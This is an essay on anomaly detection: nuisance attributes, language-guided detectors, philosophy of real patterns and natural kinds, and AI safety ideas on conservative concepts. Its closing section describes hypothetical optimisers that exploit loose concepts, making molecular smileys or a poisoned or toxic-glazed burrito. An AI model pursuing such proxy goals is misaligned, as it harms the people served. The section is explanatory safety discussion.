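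| Cars3D, Red PANDA | 98.5% | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| SmallNORB, DN2 | 90.8% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| SmallNORB, Red PANDA | 95.3% | 58.1% | 94.3% |
| Edges2Shoes, DN2 | 50.0% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| Edges2Shoes, Red PANDA | 78.1% | 71.1% | 71.9% |

Red PANDA worked well on the first two datasets. On the shoe dataset, it detected slippers much better than DN2 did, but it was also more likely to rate a pseudo-anomaly as stranger than a familiar picture.

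The reason may be that the training photographs included boots but no sandals, while the sketches included sandals but no boots. If the method forces the features of photographs and sketches to follow the same distribution, it may give photographed boots similar features to sketched sandals. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant attributes need to be distributed somewhat similarly in each group.

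Taken literally, the bus example breaks this condition completely. If every man drives a bus and every woman drives a taxi, the generator can infer the vehicle from the driver's sex, so the features don't have to record the vehicle. The detector might then accept the woman driving the bus, but it might also miss a bus parked at a taxi rank. Adding videos of women driving buses would reduce this problem, but also the need for the method.

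### Naming an attribute in words

Red PANDA needs labels and retraining for each nuisance. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with a list of captions. Its method, LAFT, uses CLIP's features for pictures and captions.

To specify hair colour, a user writes captions that contain possible values, such as "a photo of a person with brown hair". If E(t) stands for the features of caption t, LAFT takes the difference between every pair:

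Δ_ij = E(t_i) − E(t_j).

The subtraction cancels much of what the captions have in common, such as being about a person. Some differences in wording remain, so LAFT applies principal component analysis and treats the first d directions as the axes of hair colour. If c₁, …, c_d are the axes, each of length 1, and v is the list of features of a picture, then

v_guide = Σ_k ⟨v, c_k⟩ c_k and v_ignore = v − v_guide.

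The first formula keeps only the part of the features that lies along the axes, which guides the detector to hair colour. The second removes that part, so the detector ignores hair colour. A nearest-neighbour detector then scores the picture by its new features.

For example, suppose a picture has the features (3, 4) and the only colour axis is (1, 0). Guiding the detector to colour gives (3, 0), and ignoring colour gives (0, 4). If the features of two digits differ by (0.6, 0.8), ignoring colour reduces the difference to (0, 0.8), so the digits look more alike. LAFT can remove colour without also removing some of the difference between digits only if the directions for colour and for digits are at right angles.

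Yun and colleagues tested LAFT on a coloured version of MNIST. All the training pictures showed red digits from 0 to 4, and the test added the digits 5 to 9 and the colours green and blue. They also used Waterbirds, where the training pictures showed waterbirds in front of water and the test added landbirds and land backgrounds. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of novelty.

| Instruction | New digits | New colours | New birds | New backgrounds |
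|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 68.0% |
| Guide to digit or bird | 98.5% | 52.7% | 95.3% | 70.6% |
| Guide to colour or background | 51.2% | 100.0% | 59.5% | 97.6% |
| Ignore digit or bird | 63.7% | 99.9% | 63.9% | 74.5% |
| Ignore colour or background | 97.4% | 60.2% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

With the digits, ignoring colour worked almost as well as naming the digit, since the pictures vary in little else. With the birds, ignoring the background raised the AUROC for new birds by only 2.5 points, while naming the bird raised it by 13. Yun and colleagues explain that real photographs have many more attributes than the two in the labels, so removing one leaves the others. They add that it is hard to remove an attribute completely with text prompts. That seems less important here, because the AUROC for new backgrounds fell to 52.7%, which is close to chance.

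When the instruction named the bird, the detector still reacted to new backgrounds, with an AUROC of 70.6%, slightly higher than without any instruction. Naming the bird therefore suits a biologist looking for landbirds, but someone who needs the background to have no influence should name the background instead.

The second aim is more pressing when the attribute is a person's sex. Yun and colleagues used LAFT to remove sex from the features of celebrity photographs, then ran two detectors that compare pictures with captions. The test treated one sex as anomalous, so a detector that ignored sex would have an AUROC of 50%. One detector's AUROC fell from 99.4% to 50.0%. The other's fell from 96.9% to 32.4%, so sex still affected its scores, but in the opposite direction.

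The user doesn't have to predict the anomalies exactly. When the captions named only the digits in the training set, guiding LAFT to focus on the digit still gave an AUROC of 96.2%.

### Written definitions

LAFT uses words to adjust a standard of normality that comes from pictures. Some newer detectors let users write the standard themselves, usually by defining what is abnormal. In *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital that wants to flag people without masks during a flu outbreak but not at other times. They assume that a video v and a definition z together determine the correct label, y = F(v, z). Changing the definition can then change P(y|v) but not P(y|v, z), so they train their detector, LaGoVAD, on videos and definitions together.

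In *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025), the user names an abnormal event and a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, looks for it without retraining. *ESOM* (2026) describes a similar detector for live video that first converts the user's wording into a structured definition.

*VID-AD* (2026) comes closer to using a written description of normality. It uses a vision-language model to describe each picture in words, with a prompt that focuses the model on the logical rules of the scene. The detector then compares this description with descriptions of normal pictures. Visual distractions don't affect the score if the descriptions leave them out, so people can use the prompt to specify what matters.

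### Does the detector follow the definition?

Someone who types in a definition will naturally assume that the detector applies it. Several tests from 2026 suggest that it may not.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, examined part of LaGoVAD that never receives the user's definition. On a video dataset called MSAD, this part alone had an AUROC of 84.7% in a test with changing definitions, compared with 85.2% for the full model. The test asks the detector to find certain events, such as shootings, and counts both ordinary frames and other anomalies, such as explosions, as frames to leave alone. On average, 88.5% of the frames to leave alone were ordinary. The full model separated the requested events from ordinary frames with an AUROC of 89.9%, and from other anomalies with 49.4%. The overall figure is the weighted average,

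0.885 × 89.9% + 0.115 × 49.4% ≈ 85.2%.

A detector can therefore do well on this test even if it can't tell a shooting from an explosion. Song and Lee call this failure "definition blindness". When they left out the ordinary frames and requested one kind of event at a time, LaGoVAD scored between 41.0% and 49.0% on three datasets, while the best of four general vision-language models scored between 64.9% and 71.1%. These general models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow definitions better.

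Their own method, DeCoS, compares the requested definition with competing ones. If a frame scores 0.30 for a shooting, 0.26 for an explosion and 0.22 for a fight, DeCoS subtracts the mean of 0.26, which leaves 0.04, 0 and −0.04. This cancels any evidence that shows only that something is wrong. After a learned correction, DeCoS multiplies the result by a general anomaly score. It reached between 76.1% and 87.1% in the same test, but all the events came from standard benchmarks, and users may ask for more unusual ones.

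Instructions to look at only one part of an object also have limited effect. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, asked three detectors to inspect single components of manufactured objects. The AUROC of one detector, AnomalyGPT, was 90.3% when all the normal pictures were flawless, but fell to 66.3% when pictures with defects in other components also counted as normal. In one example, the researchers asked about the grey wire inside a cable, but all three detectors responded to damage on the outer insulation.

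Describing what is normal made no difference to AnomalyGPT either. Its usual prompt says what a normal object looks like and lists possible defects. Deleting either part left its AUROC on whole objects at 97.4%. It fell to 82.6% only when the researchers also deleted the object's name. They conclude that a prompt "cannot tell it what to ignore", although they don't consider this an inherent limit.

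As a remedy, Samele and colleagues gave another detector, LogSAD, a mask that hides any area of the picture that resembles the other components more than the requested one. When the instruction covered one component, the mask lowered the AUROC on the harder test, which counts defects elsewhere as normal, from 73.0% to 65.1%. The gap between the easier and harder tests shrank from 24.6 points to 8.5, but only because the mask made the detector much worse at the easier test. When the instruction covered three components, the mask raised the AUROC on the harder test from 91.8% to 95.0%.

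*Do Words Matter?* (Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for detectors that compare each patch of a picture with two vectors, one computed from descriptions of normal appearance and the other from descriptions of abnormal appearance. The score depends only on the difference between the two vectors. An adapter transforms the picture's features before the comparison, and training can rotate its output to match whatever direction the difference has. The direction therefore doesn't matter, and the words can affect the score only through the length of the difference.

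The researchers replaced the text vectors with random ones with the same difference in length and trained new adapters. Across seven medical datasets, the AUROC changed by only about 0.2 points on average. The real or artificial anomalies used in training must therefore determine what these detectors treat as abnormal, regardless of the prompt. The result doesn't apply to methods such as LAFT, which have no trained adapter to compensate for a change in wording.

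### Naming what to ignore or naming what matters

A list of nuisances can't include one that nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues reply that the list doesn't need to be complete, since removing even some nuisances helps. Omissions are also easier to notice in a list of nuisances than in a list of what matters. If the traffic department forgets to list the weather as a nuisance, the detector may raise false alarms whenever it snows, and somebody will notice and add weather to the list. If the department instead lists what matters and forgets wrong-way driving, the detector may miss wrong-way drivers without anyone finding out. Naming nuisances is therefore a good choice when anomalies are hard to foresee and false alarms do little harm. A factory that knows how its products fail will probably do better by naming what matters.

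Wrongly calling something a nuisance is more dangerous, because it also makes the detector miss anomalies without anyone noticing. Red PANDA assumes that the nuisance attribute never affects whether an input is anomalous. A traffic department might reasonably tell its detector to ignore age so that it doesn't flag older drivers, but the detector could then miss a nine-year-old at the wheel. The department could tell it to ignore age only among adults, but someone would first have to anticipate that a child might drive.

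Scientists face the same problem. Hoshen recounts how Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to find patches of mould in his Petri dishes where no bacteria were growing, which led to the discovery of penicillin. If Fleming had written a list of nuisances before leaving, mould contamination would very likely have been on it.

Even a sensible instruction can hide an anomaly when attributes are entangled. Samele and colleagues asked LogSAD to inspect the black half of a capsule. A crack had turned part of that half reddish, so the area no longer looked black and the mask could hide the crack.

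Users may also disagree about what to ignore. Liu and colleagues note that definitions of abnormality vary with culture, policy and place. A pedestrian on the road is normal in most street footage but abnormal on a motorway, and running is normal outdoors but not in a library. Users in different places can each write their own definition, so the same action can be normal under one and abnormal under another.

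Deciding what to ignore is harder when several people depend on the same alarm. During a flu outbreak, a hospital's infection-control team may want to flag every visitor without a mask, while the guards who respond to the alarm may want to hear only about fights. Separate alarms would solve this, but they wouldn't satisfy a visitor who objects to being monitored for masks. The woman driving the bus also has an interest in whether the detector ignores her sex, although she isn't one of its users. Cohen and colleagues mention legal as well as moral reasons for excluding an attribute, and where a law applies, the user may not be free to choose.

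## Is there a fact about the world that settles which differences matter?

When two departments disagree about what a shared alarm should ignore, the dispute would be easier to settle if one of them were wrong about the world. Whether either can be wrong in this way depends on whether people discover the line between signal and noise or draw it themselves. Philosophers of science have long disputed much the same question about patterns in scientific data.

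### Tasks, interests and values

People who say that we choose which differences matter may mean that the answer depends on the task, depends on somebody's interests, or expresses moral or social values. These claims need different evidence.

Dependence on the task is the easiest to show, because it only requires changing the labels and checking whether the correct classification changes, as it did for Ann and Ben's blue cube.

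To support the claim that which differences matter depends on people's interests, one has to find at least two ways of sorting that describe the world equally well, so that a person who knew all the other facts would still need a purpose to choose between them. It isn't enough that somebody has to choose the labels, because some labels might still describe the world better than others, and then people with unusual interests would just be sorting badly.

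A choice expresses moral or social values only if the options also affect people differently, in ways they could reasonably complain about. The clinic deciding whether to flag patients with darker skin faces such a choice, but many choices of nuisance variable don't affect people in this way. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) describes how astrophysicists studying starlight from the ground disregarded the dark lines that atmospheric ozone adds to it. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same lines to find out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. Griffin and the astrophysicists had different interests, but the astrophysicists weren't expressing a moral view about ozone by ignoring it.

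These claims don't imply that the sorting is arbitrary. Someone who wants to find melanomas but sets a detector to ignore the shape of moles has made a mistake by their own standard.

### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena. Data are records such as thermometer readings. Phenomena are what scientists infer from the data and try to explain, such as the melting point of lead.

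An experimenter can measure the melting point of lead by putting powdered lead in a thin tube, fixing a temperature sensor to the outside, and taking a reading as soon as the tube changes colour. Repeated readings differ slightly, perhaps because the experimenter is slow to notice the change or the sensor is not at quite the same temperature as the lead. If many small causes like these act independently, have roughly equal effects that add up, and are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the readings will be approximately normally distributed and their mean will be a good estimate of the melting point. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but no single theory could explain every reading.

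Bogen and Woodward think of phenomena as "in the world, as belonging to the natural order itself". On their view, the experimenter removes the noise to find something that was already there.

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objects that the data don't show what to remove. If F(x) is any set of data and A(x) is any pattern whatever, then

F(x) = A(x) + R(x),

where R(x) is the difference between the two. McAllister calls this difference noise, whether or not anyone has made an error. Suppose that five readings are 327.3, 327.6, 327.4, 327.7 and 327.5 °C. The table divides them in four ways.

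| Pattern | Values of the pattern (°C) | Noise (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 327.5 each time | −0.2, +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, 0 |
| Rising line | 327.40, 327.45, 327.50, 327.55, 327.60 | −0.10, +0.15, −0.10, +0.15, −0.10 |
| Alternating | 327.40, 327.65, 327.40, 327.65, 327.40 | −0.10, −0.05, 0, +0.05, +0.10 |
| The readings themselves | 327.3, 327.6, 327.4, 327.7, 327.5 | 0 each time |

Only the first pattern gives lead a fixed melting point; in the others the melting point varies, as if it depended on some unidentified condition. McAllister argues that all such patterns equally qualify as the phenomenon. One scientist may study the approximate constancy of the melting point while another studies how it depends on air pressure or a magnetic field.

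McAllister argues that Bogen and Woodward can't avoid this conclusion by requiring the pattern to be simple or stable, because infinitely many patterns have any given property, and every data set contains all of them at some level of noise. To get a short list, one also has to limit the noise. A limit of zero leaves only a copy of the readings, which explains nothing, and investigators have to stipulate any other limit. Kepler, for example, described the planets' orbits as ellipses and accepted some discrepancies, while Newton described more complicated curves that account for the pull of other bodies and leave smaller discrepancies. McAllister concludes that "phenomenon" is a label that investigators give to the patterns they want to explain.

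The argument resembles Watanabe's theorem about similarity in that no candidate stands out when all are counted equally. This raises the question of whether investigators have good reason to count them equally.

### Woodward's answer

The main point of Woodward's reply, *Data and Phenomena: A Restatement and Defense* (2011), is that the assumptions investigators bring to their data are hypotheses supported by evidence rather than stipulations. For example, if chemists have good evidence that an element's melting point depends only on its atomic number, they have a reason to look for a flat line in the readings for lead. McAllister's *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2009) responds to an earlier version of Woodward's paper.

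McAllister answers that this evidence must itself be a pattern in some earlier data, which also contained infinitely many patterns. The assumption therefore only moves the problem to the earlier data.

This would be a serious objection if every set of data had to justify its own interpretation without outside help, but by that standard nobody could know that the next piece of lead will melt near 327 °C rather than at 500 °C. Brading, in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, argues that the challenge deserves a scientific realist's attention only if it amounts to more than general scepticism. (A scientific realist holds that successful theories describe the world at least roughly as it is.) Without that scepticism, Brading says, the patterns are no longer equal, because some are robust, meaning that they recur when people repeat the procedure and can also be found by different methods.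 This robustness is close to the stability across environments that invariant risk minimisation is designed to find.

Brading compares the case to Newton's first law, by which a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. One can choose any body as the standard of uniform motion and invent forces to explain how the others move. But some choices allow a few simple laws of force to cover everything, which is a substantial fact about the world that might have been otherwise.

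The lead readings show what robustness adds. For the first five, the alternating pattern has an average error of 0.06 °C and the constant pattern 0.12 °C, so the alternating pattern looks better. Suppose the next five readings are 327.4, 327.6, 327.3, 327.6 and 327.5. The constant pattern's average error is then 0.10 °C, about the same as before, but the alternating pattern's rises to 0.23 °C. McAllister would say that the new readings still contain the alternating pattern, only with more noise. That is arithmetically true, but nobody stipulated that the noise would nearly quadruple. A metalworker who relied on the alternating pattern would make worse predictions, whatever their interests were.

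McAllister is more persuasive against another of Woodward's suggestions, that a pattern corresponds to a phenomenon only if the noise around it is random. His counterexample is the faint microwave radiation that reaches the Earth from all over the sky. Its temperature is almost uniform, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. One side of the sky is a few thousandths of a degree warmer than the other because the Earth is moving. The temperature also fluctuates irregularly by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, and cosmologists have learned from these fluctuations how matter clumped together in the early universe. Anyone who subtracts one of these patterns finds the others in what is left, so the noise is never random. Cosmologists nonetheless treat each pattern as evidence of a real process. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who had set out to study how satellites reflect radio waves,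 originally counted all of the patterns as noise.

Brading similarly accepts that different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests. Robustness can therefore rule out the alternating melting point without showing that the world has a single correct structure.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approached the problem through the dispute in philosophy of mind over whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of predicting what someone will do. He argued that beliefs are patterns, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a copy of every digit. For example, a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described as "01, five hundred times". Most strings have no such short description. For any code fixed in advance, fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 binary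 digits shorter than itself.

Dennett also expected a real pattern to support better-than-chance predictions. Several patterns in the same data can do this with different amounts of noise, and he accepted that people might choose between them according to how much error they can tolerate. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes.

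James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened the criterion in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) by also requiring a real pattern to be indispensable, partly to limit the number of real patterns. Roughly, a pattern fails this requirement if some physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern that takes less computation to unpack.

In a 2026 chapter, McAllister rejects all these criteria. His main example is a global set of sea height measurements, in which oceanographers find several patterns.

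| Pattern | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The sea bulges at the equator | About 20 km higher there than at the poles | The Earth's rotation |
| Broad hills and valleys | About 150 m higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka | Uneven gravity, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed |
| Regional and local differences | About 0.2 m higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end | Tides, currents, wind, air pressure, temperature and salt |

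Oceanographers who study currents have to subtract the bulge and the effects of gravity, while geophysicists who study gravity treat the currents as noise, and nobody thinks either group is wrong about the sea.

According to McAllister, Ladyman and Ross's definition would allow only one of these patterns to be real, and the choice between them seems to be a matter of convenience. This reading of the definition may be too strict. Knowing about the bulge doesn't help predict the difference between the two ends of the canal, so neither pattern makes the other dispensable, and both could meet the definition.

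He also argues that a short description is an unreliable sign of reality. Suppose a real cause produces pattern P and nothing produces pattern Q. An experimenter could rearrange the other causes to produce new data that Q describes more briefly than P does. But this rearrangement gives Q a cause. If someone secretly warmed the sensor before every second reading, the alternating pattern would describe the readings well, and it would be right to conclude that something was alternating.

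McAllister's positive argument is that every pattern is real if any is, because the world produces the whole of a data set and so something in the world must produce each component into which people can divide it. This doesn't follow, because a total can have causes without every component of every division having one. Suppose a household's £10 electricity bill consists of £7 for a heater and £3 for lamps. One can also write £10 as £25 minus £15, but nothing in the house used £25 worth of electricity. One can tell the divisions apart by checking what happens when something is removed. If the household stops using the heater, the bill falls by £7. Similarly, the tides would be much smaller without the Moon, while most of the patterns that one could subtract from the sea-level data correspond to nothing that anyone could remove or change.

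McAllister denies that his view is a form of relativism, because he thinks that all structures exist for all observers, who differ only in which ones they choose to study. Someone can therefore believe that what counts as noise depends on observers' interests without believing that what exists depends on them.

### Replies from the same book

McAllister's chapter appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Other contributors to the book think that some patterns do have a better claim to reality than others, but the two contributors discussed here don't address his argument directly.

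Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, argues that scientists accept that an object exists when different kinds of measurement point to it. For instance, several very different processes gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of atoms or molecules in a standard amount of a substance, which persuaded some of the last doubters that atoms exist. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale evidence from rocks and fossils, but scientists accepted the idea only after magnetic data from the ocean floor supported it.

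A single data set doesn't allow this kind of check, and McAllister's argument is persuasive largely because he considers one data set at a time. He does point out that a pool of all the observations scientists will ever make would still contain every pattern, but such a pool leaves out how people obtained the numbers. Two unrelated instruments that agree on a value give better evidence than two matching readings from one instrument, because the two instruments are unlikely to have the same faults.

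Checks of this kind also guard against patterns that people read into data. Tyler Millhouse, one of the book's editors, has proposed a criterion for how real a pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute quotes him as saying that human pattern-finders are "on a hair-trigger". One of his examples is a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity. McAllister could reply that the bright spots were evidence of something, perhaps random variation in the scanner. But an investigator needs to know what a pattern is evidence of, and these spots were not evidence that the salmon was thinking.

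Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, gives a more mathematical reason for treating patterns differently. A physicist can describe a sealed box of water a few centimetres across by the position and velocity of each of its roughly 10²⁴ molecules, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. The physicist can also describe how density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. These few quantities obey their own equations to a good approximation, so the physicist can predict how they will change without following the molecules. Most selections from the full description don't have this property. For example, nobody could predict the paths of a hundred arbitrarily chosen molecules from their positions and velocities alone, because other molecules keep hitting them.

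Wallace says that the fluid's following its own equations is a mathematical fact, not a pragmatic one, and that someone could discover it without any interest in fluids. But the choice of how to describe the fluid in words is partly practical, and the best description depends on the scale. An engineer designing a pipe and a chemist studying a reaction can describe the same water differently and both be correct.

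Wallace also wonders what the word "real" adds. A scientist who uses the fluid description and calls fluids real does the same science as one who uses it without calling them real. The dispute over whether every pattern is real therefore seems less important for novelty detection. A designer needs to know which patterns allow predictions about things that somebody cares about, and McAllister's argument does not settle that.

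### Kinds that causes hold together

The case that a fact about the world settles which differences matter is strongest for natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. The philosopher Richard Boyd described many of these as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together.

Psoriasis, for example, causes raised, scaly patches on the skin, and many people who have it also get pitted nails or painful joints. These symptoms go together because the same disturbance of the immune system produces them, and some drugs that suppress it help both the skin and the joints. A doctor who recognises the patches can therefore make predictions about nails, joints and treatment. The doctor can predict almost nothing about the patient from the day of the week on which someone took a photograph.

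This explains why most of the infinitely many possible groupings are useless to everyone. It also supports the view that a dermatologist who lumps psoriasis with eczema has missed something, even if no current purpose requires the distinction. Ladyman makes a similar claim about real patterns in general, that people who don't recognise them are missing something about reality.

Realists can also point out that different learners often arrive at the same categories. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in New Guinea in the 1920s, reported that the local people had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished. This may be because most birds breed only with their own kind, which keeps the groups distinct. That explains the match better than a shared purpose does, since the local people hunted birds and Mayr classified specimens for museums. Similarly, Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued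 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, agree more about which things are similar as they become more capable. They suggest this is because the networks all model the same world.

Agreement between learners is good evidence that a grouping is real, unless they have a lot in common, in which case it may reflect how they learn. Nine of the ten networks that Vaze and colleagues tested grouped the Clevr-4 scenes mainly by shape, although other groupings were equally good. An observer who knew only that the networks agreed might have concluded that shape was the only real grouping. Mayr and the people of New Guinea also had the same kind of eyes, and they might have agreed less about insects that differ mainly in smell.

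Even perfect agreement among the networks wouldn't show that other groupings are less real. If all ten had sorted the scenes by shape, the scenes would still have differed in colour.

### One true division, or several?

Natural kinds can settle what a detector should ignore only if they yield a single answer, or at least a ranking of the possible answers, and often they yield neither.

All uranium atoms have 92 protons, so they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. They differ in their number of neutrons, which is why uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor and uranium-238 can't. A chemist has good reason to treat this difference as a nuisance, but it may be the only one that matters to a weapons inspector. Whether we group atoms by protons alone or by neutrons as well, the atoms in each group share properties that have a common cause, and neither the chemist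 nor the inspector is mistaken about uranium.

Biologists also group species in more than one way, and *Biological species* describes two systems. Evolutionary systematics groups species by common ancestry and by how much they have changed in form. Cladistics uses only ancestry, so a group must contain an ancestral species and all its descendants. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so a cladistic group that contains crocodiles and lizards must also contain birds. Evolutionary systematics can put birds in a class of their own because they have changed so much. Suppose a detector trained only on crocodiles and lizards, all labelled "reptile", receives a picture of a sparrow. The sparrow is a new class under evolutionary systematics and an unfamiliar reptile under cladistics, and both classifications are based on facts about sparrows.

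Species raise a similar problem. The philosopher Michael Ruse argued that species are probably real because different ways of defining them pick out the same groups. Ereshefsky (2019), in *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem*, considers Ruse's arguments important but flawed, and holds that the most important feature of species is that they are historical entities. The definitions don't always agree. For example, a definition based on interbreeding can't classify the many organisms that reproduce without mating.

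Ladyman, a realist, accepts that some scientific classifications cut across each other. A few elements can go in more than one place in the periodic table, depending on which aspects of their chemistry one emphasises. He also quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if it was small enough for one's purposes, so that even a planet can be a particle in some calculations. But purposes alone don't determine which descriptions work. Classical mechanics can't describe how electrons behave, however convenient that would be.

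The same difficulty arises for photographs of skin. Psoriasis and camera models are both clusters with a common cause. Pictures from the same camera model tend to share a resolution, a colour balance and a characteristic distortion, because the same kind of lens and sensor produced them. A forensic examiner can use these properties to trace a picture to its source, and different kinds of measurement will confirm the answer. By the realist's own test, camera models are as good a category as diseases. Dermatologists ignore them because they are irrelevant to diagnosis.

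A realist could reply that some real divisions are more important than others because they support more predictions. Doctors can use the division between psoriasis and eczema to learn about symptoms, causes and treatments in millions of people, while the division between two cameras helps them learn only about pictures. This is a sensible reason to teach medical students about diseases first, and it may explain why categories like "uranium" are useful to so many people. But it gives the forensic examiner no reason to look for psoriasis. The number of predictions a division supports and its relevance to a particular question are both facts, but the division that supports the most predictions can be less relevant to the question than another.

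Another possible reply is that purposes can be criticized. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, and that using a photograph to help cure the sick, for instance, is objectively better than many other uses of it. If they are right, there may well be a fact about which differences ought to matter, at least in some cases. But it would be a moral fact, which no one could find by measuring the skin more carefully.

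The existence of a natural cluster also doesn't show what people should do about it. Red hair, skin that burns easily and a raised risk of melanoma tend to occur together, largely because of variants of the MC1R gene. A dermatologist has good reason to want a system that detects this cluster. But parents would be right to object if a school's security camera flagged their red-haired children as anomalies, even though it would be responding to the same cluster.

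## What follows for an AI system told to stay close to familiar examples?

An AI system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can create unfamiliar inputs itself, whereas a classifier encounters them by chance. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the danger in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital. One early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of what it should produce. The simplest concept that separates these faces from the other examples may also include tiny molecular smiley faces. A system that maximised the number of instances would then make molecular smileys, because the same amount of matter yields far more of them than of smiling people.

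Yudkowsky suggests that the system should instead learn a conservative concept, one that is simple but also "classifies as few instances as possible as positive". Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
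| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule would accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. The last is the most conservative, but it isn't simple and allows nothing new. Yudkowsky wants a rule somewhere in between. A rule's simplicity depends on the available vocabulary, since someone without the concept of a prime number would have to list all seven numbers.

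### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is a system that has to make a safe burrito. People show it five burritos and five other things. The concept it learns must allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its molecules, but not one that contains botulinum toxin. Adding poisoned burritos as negative examples may not be enough, because a system that learns to avoid botulinum toxin may still use ricin. Yudkowsky hopes that a conservative concept would exclude poisons nobody had thought of, because none of the good burritos contained them.

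It is hard to decide how a sixth burrito may differ from the five examples. Burritos vary in filling, size, plate colour and traces of many chemicals. Suppose the system accepts a burrito only if every measured attribute lies within the range of the five examples. On any one attribute, an ordinary sixth burrito has a 1/6 chance of being the lowest of the six and a 1/6 chance of being the highest, so it passes with probability 2/3. If the attributes are independent, it passes on all of them with probability (2/3)^d, where d is the number of attributes. That is 20% for four attributes and 0.03% for twenty. With 1,000 examples, 96% of ordinary burritos would pass on twenty attributes, but only about 14% on 1,000 attributes. The system could aim for the middle of each range, but it can't control every trace chemical in the ingredients.

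If the designers list trace chemicals as a nuisance variable, the system can cook again. But it would then also ignore trace amounts of botulinum toxin, which can be fatal in a dose of less than a milligram.

The examples can't show which attributes belong on the list. Suppose all five burritos came on white plates and none contained toxin. Neither attribute varied, so a rule that forbids anything absent from the examples will exclude both blue plates and toxin. People allow the blue plate because they know that plate colour doesn't usually make anyone ill, though some bright red and yellow glazes contain cadmium or lead.

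The proposal still has an advantage, because if the system holds constant everything that isn't on the list, forgetting to list an attribute usually leaves someone without a burrito rather than killing them. As with any list of nuisances, a wrong entry is more dangerous than an omission. The system may also fail to represent an attribute, such as a burrito's chemistry, and then it can't hold that attribute constant. Yudkowsky points out that two burritos can look identical although one is poisonous, so the concept should cover the burritos themselves and not pictures of them.

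A familiar burrito can also be dangerous if something else about the situation is new. For example, a peanut sauce that harmed none of the earlier customers could kill a new customer with a peanut allergy.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them rather than by building molecular machinery to assemble it, and it could flag any unusual step for a person to check. But he warns that a powerful search may find dangerous instances even within a conservative concept. A mistake in the list is therefore worse for such a system than for an ordinary detector. A cook who picks plates at random will rarely get one with a toxic glaze, but a system that looks for the cheapest burrito will choose the toxic glaze every time if that glaze is the cheapest.

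A large penalty for false positives is not enough to make a classifier learn a conservative concept, contrary to what a commenter on the page suggests. The penalty applies only to mistakes on labelled examples. If no example contains poison, a rule that permits poison makes no mistakes on them, so raising the penalty does not count against that rule.

### When features come apart

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studies what happens when features that used to occur together stop doing so. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. In a heart transplant, the heart stops without the other two, so a police robot that used the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a concept loses its clear meaning as someone moves to a more detailed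 model of the world.

Suppose a system earns a reward for each red cube, in a world that contains only red cubes and yellow spheres. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the rule

R = w × (number of cubes) + (1 − w) × (number of red objects)

gives the same reward as the original. Three red cubes earn 3 whatever w is. If a blue cube appears as well, the reward becomes 3 + w, which can be anything from 3 to 4. In Armstrong's account, a reward has splintered when its simple extensions to the new model disagree.

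Armstrong proposes that a system generate several extensions, then either ask a person to choose or find an action that does well under all of them. For instance, a classifier meant to find collapsed lungs in X-rays may have learned to find the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. A better system would produce one detector for collapsed lungs and another for drains, and ask the hospital which it wanted.

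An AI system can save its caution for differences that matter to some of its possible goals and not others, which is better than treating every difference as a reason for caution. Suppose a burrito system considers two possible goals, "make something that tastes like a burrito" and "make something that nourishes the customer". A blue plate affects neither, so the system can continue. A toxin undetectable by taste or sight affects only the second, so the system should stop and ask. But what counts as a nuisance now depends on which goals the system considers. If they were only "tastes like a burrito" and "looks like a burrito", the toxin would affect neither and the system would serve the burrito.

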